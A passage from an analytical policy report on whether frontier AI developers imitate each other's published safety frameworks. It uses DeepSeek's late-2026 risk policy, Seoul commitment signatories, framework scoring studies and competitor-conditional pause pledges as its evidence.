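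A developer that thinks in terms of compliance will also respond to foreign law if it has enough to lose abroad. Graylin reports that Chinese laboratories earn little from text-based AI services at home, and that a growing share of their revenue comes from abroad. That makes European rules expensive to ignore. DeepSeek published its policy four months after the Commission gained its enforcement powers, and took some of the wording from the European Code.

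## What the cases show about imitation between competitors

DeepSeek had been able to read its rivals' frameworks for years, and by 2026 it also had regulators in Beijing and Brussels to consider. Its policy alone can't show which of these influenced it. The signatories offer a comparison, because some of them promised a framework and didn't publish one.

### Signatories that published nothing

By December 2025, ten months after the deadline, METR had found frameworks from twelve of the twenty signatories. It listed none from 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute or Zhipu (Z.ai). IBM had only summarised its existing AI governance, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on devices such as phones.

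The pledge explains less than the 60% figure suggests, because Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Magic had published frameworks before they signed. Of the other sixteen companies, which apparently had no framework when they signed, eight went on to publish one. If a public promise to two governments led only half of these companies to publish, competitors' example alone would be unlikely to persuade more of them.

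The Future of Life Institute checked a smaller group of leading companies for its July 2026 index and found frameworks at five of nine.

| Company | Seoul signatory? | Framework in the July 2026 index? | Known change by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | |
| Z.ai | Yes | No | Staged release of GLM-5.3 and co-authorship of general guidance, but no framework of its own |
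| Mistral | Yes | No | None |
| Alibaba | No | No | None |
| DeepSeek | No | No | Risk management policy published on 3 December |

No other signatory is known to have published a framework since METR's count, so the total is probably still twelve of twenty.

Whether a developer has a safety framework is a crude measure of its safety practices. The institute's reviewers gave xAI a D for its framework and gave Z.ai and Alibaba, which had none, a D-. xAI's overall score was lower than either company's. According to the index, xAI's procedures don't link crossing a threshold to any decision about deployment.

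### What nine companies can show

In July, five of the seven signatories in the index had a framework and neither of the two non-signatories did. Chance could easily produce this apparent effect of signing. If five of the nine companies were picked at random to have frameworks, both non-signatories would go without one time in six. Nine companies form 36 possible pairs, and the four without frameworks form six of them.

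The comparison also includes three companies that can't show an effect of signing, because they published their frameworks before the summit. Anthropic and OpenAI did so in 2023, and Google DeepMind a few days before the summit. Among the other six companies, two of the four signatories (Meta and xAI) had a framework, and neither of the two non-signatories did. If two of those six companies were picked at random, both would be signatories 40% of the time (6 of 15 possible pairs).

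DeepSeek's policy removes even this difference, because the proportion is now half in both groups (two of four signatories and one of two non-signatories).

Signing may still have an effect. Suppose it doubled a company's chance of publishing, from 30% to 60%. In a group of four signatories and two non-signatories, the non-signatories would still publish at an equal or higher rate about a third of the time. The group is also too small to have shown an effect convincingly. Even if all four signatories had published and neither non-signatory had, chance alone would produce that split one time in 15.

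A small sample can refute a general claim more easily than it can support one. DeepSeek shows that a company can write a policy without having signed in Seoul, while Z.ai and Mistral show that a company can sign and publish nothing.

A wider count gives a larger gap. Of six Chinese non-signatories at or near the frontier (Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Tencent), only DeepSeek has a broad policy, compared with twelve of the twenty signatories. If the policies were distributed at random among these 26 companies, the six would have one or none about 8% of the time. But none of the three Chinese signatories has a known framework, so within China the non-signatories are ahead by one company.

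### How closely the adopters copied each other

If competitors imitate each other's safety policies, their published frameworks should resemble the best one. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's came first with 34% and Cohere's last with 8%. The median was 18%, so a company with a typical score would have nearly doubled it by copying Anthropic's framework.

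A company that adopted its competitors' best practice on each criterion would score even higher, at 51%. The table shows how far a typical framework falls short in each area.

| Area | Median framework | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% |

The gap is widest in governance, where copying should be easiest. Appointing a risk officer or involving internal auditors requires no new science, and other industries have done both for decades. Yet only Anthropic had documented a role similar to a risk officer, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

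The idea of having a framework spread among the signatories, along with a fairly standard list of dangers, but the demanding clauses spread much less. This fits DiMaggio and Powell's idea that organisations copy whatever looks legitimate. Stelling and colleagues graded only what the documents promised, so a low score doesn't mean that a company does nothing in practice.

### National borders

Among the nine companies in the index, country predicts who had a framework better than signing the Seoul commitments does. All five American companies had one (counting Google DeepMind, which is based in London but belongs to Google), and none of the other four did. If the five frameworks were assigned to companies at random, this split would occur only one time in 126. That figure overstates the evidence, because anyone who searches nine companies for a pattern will probably find one.

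METR's list of published safety policies includes companies outside the United States, among them Naver in South Korea, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Cohere in Canada. China looks more distinctive, because none of its three signatories had published a policy, compared with twelve of the other seventeen. If publication were unrelated to country, all three would be missing by chance about 5% of the time. Two of the three had signed only ten months before the count, so they had had less time to publish.

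Chinese safety documents draw heavily on foreign ones, which suggests that imitation does not stop at China's border. China's industry pledge repeated parts of the Seoul commitments, the Shanghai AI Laboratory tested models with British software, and DeepSeek used a European Union definition.

Foreign ideas about safety reached Chinese developers through an industry alliance, a state-backed laboratory and a consultancy. There is little sign that any developer took them directly from a foreign competitor. AI Frontiers describes this as the "organic diffusion" of good practice through locally grown institutions, which fits the cases better than the view that China was closed to foreign ideas. Delays at each stage would also help explain why Chinese companies were late.

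### Late imitation

Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, and DeepSeek published its own 39 months later. Perhaps companies copy each other only when their own models approach the frontier. Until then, a policy takes staff time and restricts nothing the company is able to build.

The claim that developers imitate their competitors would be hard to disprove if any policy, however late, counted as evidence for it. A stricter test is whether the developers closest to the frontier published first, and they didn't. Magic published a policy within 11 months of Anthropic, before Magic had released a product. Moonshot had the strongest open-weight model in October 2026, but its limit covers only hacking. Z.ai compared GLM-5.3 with a leading Anthropic model on cyber defence in August and still has no safety framework.

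DeepSeek's history doesn't fit well with the idea that developers publish safety policies as they near the frontier. In January 2025, the Carnegie Endowment described DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model as a competitor to OpenAI's o1, although OpenAI had already announced the stronger o3. DeepSeek published no safety policy then. By November 2026, Concordia AI had rated the dangerous capabilities of an updated V4 Pro below those of the best closed and open models in all five areas it tested. DeepSeek published its policy a week later, when it was probably further from the frontier than it had been with R1. V4.1-Flash is a partial exception because it was strong at hacking.

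This explanation would be stronger if it depended on a model's absolute ability rather than its distance from the leader. Concordia AI found that V4 Pro could help people find and exploit software flaws, and that it beat human baselines on some biology tests. A developer might reasonably write a policy when its model can do such things, even if several rivals' models do them better. But the developer would then be responding to danger, which it could do without copying anyone.

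### Practice without documents

Companies might also adopt their competitors' safety practices without publishing a policy. They could test for severe risks, add filters or delay a release, and see no reason to commit themselves in writing. In that case, counting published frameworks would greatly understate how much companies imitate each other.

Chang and Hsiao, in *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*, relay a South China Morning Post report that DeepSeek had completed a frontier risk evaluation and kept the results private. The Post relied on unnamed sources and gave no details of the evaluation's scope or timing. If the report is right, DeepSeek's silence before December 2026 was at least partly a decision not to publish.

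Z.ai is a clearer case. In August 2026 it held back the weights of GLM-5.3, citing safety. A Concordia AI researcher said they knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly justifying a delay that way, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). Z.ai also screened risky requests, monitored the model's work and trained it to refuse malicious tasks. It had promised to publish a framework two years earlier but had not done so.

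Outside tests suggest that such practices spread late and unevenly. R1 failed badly under jailbreaks, and Kimi K2.5 refused few requests related to weapons. Both models should have had fairly strong safeguards if these practices had been common in 2025 and early 2026. In July 2026, Kimi K3's safeguards still didn't stop it from attempting cyberattacks.

Concordia AI found the August version of DeepSeek's V4 Pro substantially safer than the April version, with guardrails that performed at least as well as those of comparable open-weight models. Determined jailbreaking still cut its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. The improvement came before DeepSeek's policy, so the company may have changed its practice a few months before it issued the document.

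SemiAnalysis counted only published results, so its count can't show whether developers also test privately. Developers can also abandon a practice more easily if they haven't published it. Z.ai has not promised to delay its next model, and outsiders might not notice if it stopped testing.

### Regulation as a substitute

Existing regulation is a weak explanation for the Chinese developers' missing frameworks. These developers already answer to regulators, so they may see no need for a voluntary policy as well, but the regulations mostly don't cover what a framework would.

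Antipov notes that China has no compulsory test of dangerous capabilities for frontier developers, and that the national governance framework of September 2026 sets no binding thresholds for the most powerful models. Chinese rules can replace a company's policy on illegal content, but they contain little that could replace a policy on cyberattacks or loss of control.

American companies also did the opposite of what this explanation would predict, writing more because legal deadlines were approaching.

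Mistral is the best case for substitution, because a legal duty to report to a regulator may have replaced a voluntary promise to inform the public. It is the leading European developer and signed the EU's Code of Practice, but it had no published framework in July 2026. The Code doesn't always require publication, so Mistral could have a complete framework that outsiders have never seen.

Regulation could also discourage publication without replacing it. Chang and Hsiao report that Beijing's caution leads companies to keep information about AI risks confidential. A Chinese developer that finds that its model could help people build weapons may prefer to tell an official privately or tell nobody, and the public record would look the same either way.

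### Open weights

Most Western frameworks rely heavily on measures that work only while the developer controls the model, so a developer that releases its weights can't simply copy those frameworks. If this is what held companies back from publishing safety policies, developers of open models should be slower to publish, and their policies should look different.

Z.ai, Mistral, DeepSeek and Moonshot all publish the weights of leading models, and none had a safety framework in mid-2026. DeepSeek later wrote a policy based on the difference between hosting a model and releasing its weights. ChinaTechNews reports that others have described it as China's first frontier risk policy tailored to open weights. Moonshot's limit also applies specifically to open weights.

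Open-weight developers may also disagree with Western frameworks in principle. Popa (2026), in *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI*, reports that Tang Jie of Z.ai believes AI security comes from openness, not barriers. A framework that treats publishing weights mainly as a danger would contradict that belief. Yet Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 only a month after Popa's article, so it evidently accepted some barriers when it had a specific model to release.

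Meta is the main evidence that a developer can write a safety framework while releasing open weights. It did so in early 2025, when it was still publishing the weights of its Llama models. Open weights can help explain the form of DeepSeek's policy and perhaps why it came late, but they can't explain why Alibaba, which has kept its recent flagship models closed, still has no framework.

### What moved DeepSeek

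DeepSeek's policy is the only broad one from a frontier-capable non-signatory, so the case for imitation between competitors depends heavily on how that policy came about. Imitation, government pressure and Concordia AI's help could each have contributed.

The case for imitation is stronger among the Chinese developers. Z.ai delayed the release of its weights in August, Moonshot removed hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, and DeepSeek published its policy in December. The three compete for many of the same users, and each would have noticed if the others began to look more responsible. But they could also have acted in this sequence by reacting separately to the same events that year, as their models became much better at hacking, foreign governments tested Chinese models and published poor results, and Beijing drafted export controls.

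Imitation of American companies is less likely. Anthropic's framework had been public for 39 months and OpenAI's for three years, so the frameworks alone don't explain why DeepSeek acted in December 2026. Both companies had made safety announcements shortly before. 刘 reports that OpenAI said on 18 November that it had paused some internal training to meet its safety standards. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves. These announcements might have affected the publication date, but DeepSeek must have commissioned Concordia AI's tests earlier, and it is unlikely to have set up an ethics committee in the three days after Amodei's proposal.

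As an explanation, government pressure at home has the advantage of being partly new. Tech Policy Press emphasises that President Xi's speech in July called for openness, but also for stronger awareness of risk and for AI that stays secure and controllable. The law required DeepSeek to have an ethics committee, and the company registered its foreign releases with the authorities in October. There is also a precedent, which Chow noted in *DeepSeek sheds light on data collection for AI training*. The company published an earlier document on its training data and its models' risks while Beijing was increasing its oversight of the industry.

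Official pressure does not easily explain why DeepSeek published a safety policy, because Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent answer to the same authorities and have published nothing comparable. No known Chinese rule called for a public policy. If official caution kept DeepSeek's earlier evaluation private, something must have changed before the company could publish a policy that discusses loss of control. Xi's speech might have been that change, since it made the subject safer to raise. DeepSeek is also partly owned by the state, which could explain why it published before the larger companies, though no public document shows that an official asked it to.

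Concordia AI's role is much better documented. It co-wrote the framework that supplied the red-line categories, and DeepSeek paid it to test a model the week before the policy appeared. It may also have supplied the European wording. In 2026 the European AI Office selected Concordia AI and 19 other organisations for a workshop on outside evaluators, so it knew the Commission's requirements well.

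However, an adviser's involvement shows how a company wrote a policy, but not why it wanted one. Concordia AI offers consulting to developers generally, and its framework had been free to download since July 2025. DeepSeek may have looked for help only after deciding to publish.

Fundraising is another possible motive. Peng (2026) reported in October, in *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split*, that DeepSeek was raising at least $12 billion with backing from Tencent. Investors committing that much might want evidence that the company had its legal and political risks under control, and a twelve-page policy would be an easy way to reassure them. Tencent probably did not insist on one, since it has no known framework itself.

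On balance, the intermediary route best explains the policy's content. Pressure from regulators, and perhaps investors, explains the decision to publish better than the example of American rivals does, because the pressure increased in 2026 while the example had been there all along. Imitation of Z.ai and Moonshot remains possible, and would become more plausible if Alibaba or ByteDance published a similar policy in the next year without a legal deadline or a contract with Concordia AI.

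### Pause promises that depend on competitors

Imitation can also lead companies that have frameworks to loosen them because others have none. The clearest examples are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. The Future of Life Institute reports that they have weakened their pause promises, some of which now depend on what competitors do.

Anthropic made its change in February 2026, in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It reasoned that if a careful developer stops alone, less careful ones set the pace, and the world may end up less safe. OpenAI already had a clause that lets it relax its requirements after a competitor's unsafe release, though it promises to announce any such change and confirm that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. Google DeepMind says in its framework that its measures will protect society only if other developers take similar ones.

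Later in 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive also expressed support. The institute found that all these statements were heavily conditional. A pause would begin only if several well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on identical terms that others could verify.

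When a pause depends on every leading developer joining, one company that refuses has more influence than one that agrees. If ten companies must join and each independently has a 90% chance of doing so, all ten will join only about 35% of the time. DeepSeek's policy makes it slightly more likely that one more company will take part, but Alibaba, Mistral or any other leading developer could still prevent the pause by staying out.

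Relative thresholds can make the problem worse. If a developer published the weights of a very capable hacking model with weak safeguards, OpenAI could use its clause to relax the safeguards on its own next model. DeepSeek's reference point would also rise, so a model that had needed committee approval might now need only an ordinary assessment. Its release could then give another company a reason to relax its safeguards. Each company would end up with a lower standard without breaking its policy. Stelling and colleagues warn of this kind of collective weakening because several of the frameworks they studied measure risk against competitors.

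These conditions have a reasonable defence. If stopping alone wouldn't reduce the danger, a company that promises to stop alone is offering to give up its position for nothing, and probably won't keep the promise. A conditional promise, like those in many arms control agreements, is more believable, and it can encourage others to join because they know their restraint will be matched.

According to the institute, the proposals don't define what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide. A competitor can't meet a condition that nobody has specified, so for now the conditions mainly let companies avoid pausing.

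Non-signatories may also be a weaker reason for such clauses than they seem. If all developers improve at the same speed, one that is eight months behind catches up only if the leader pauses for eight months. CAISI estimated in April that DeepSeek was about eight months behind, and Kimi K3.1 Pro reached an American model's level after 93 days. Anthropic postponed its next training run from November to January, which is a shorter delay than either gap. But OpenAI was only one point behind Anthropic on one broad index in October. The competitor most likely to overtake during a short pause is another American signatory with its own framework.

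Chinese developers are a bigger obstacle to a long pause than to a short one, because a long pause would give them time to catch up. DeepSeek's policy doesn't yet do much to remove that obstacle, since its known conditions mostly apply to releasing models, not training them.
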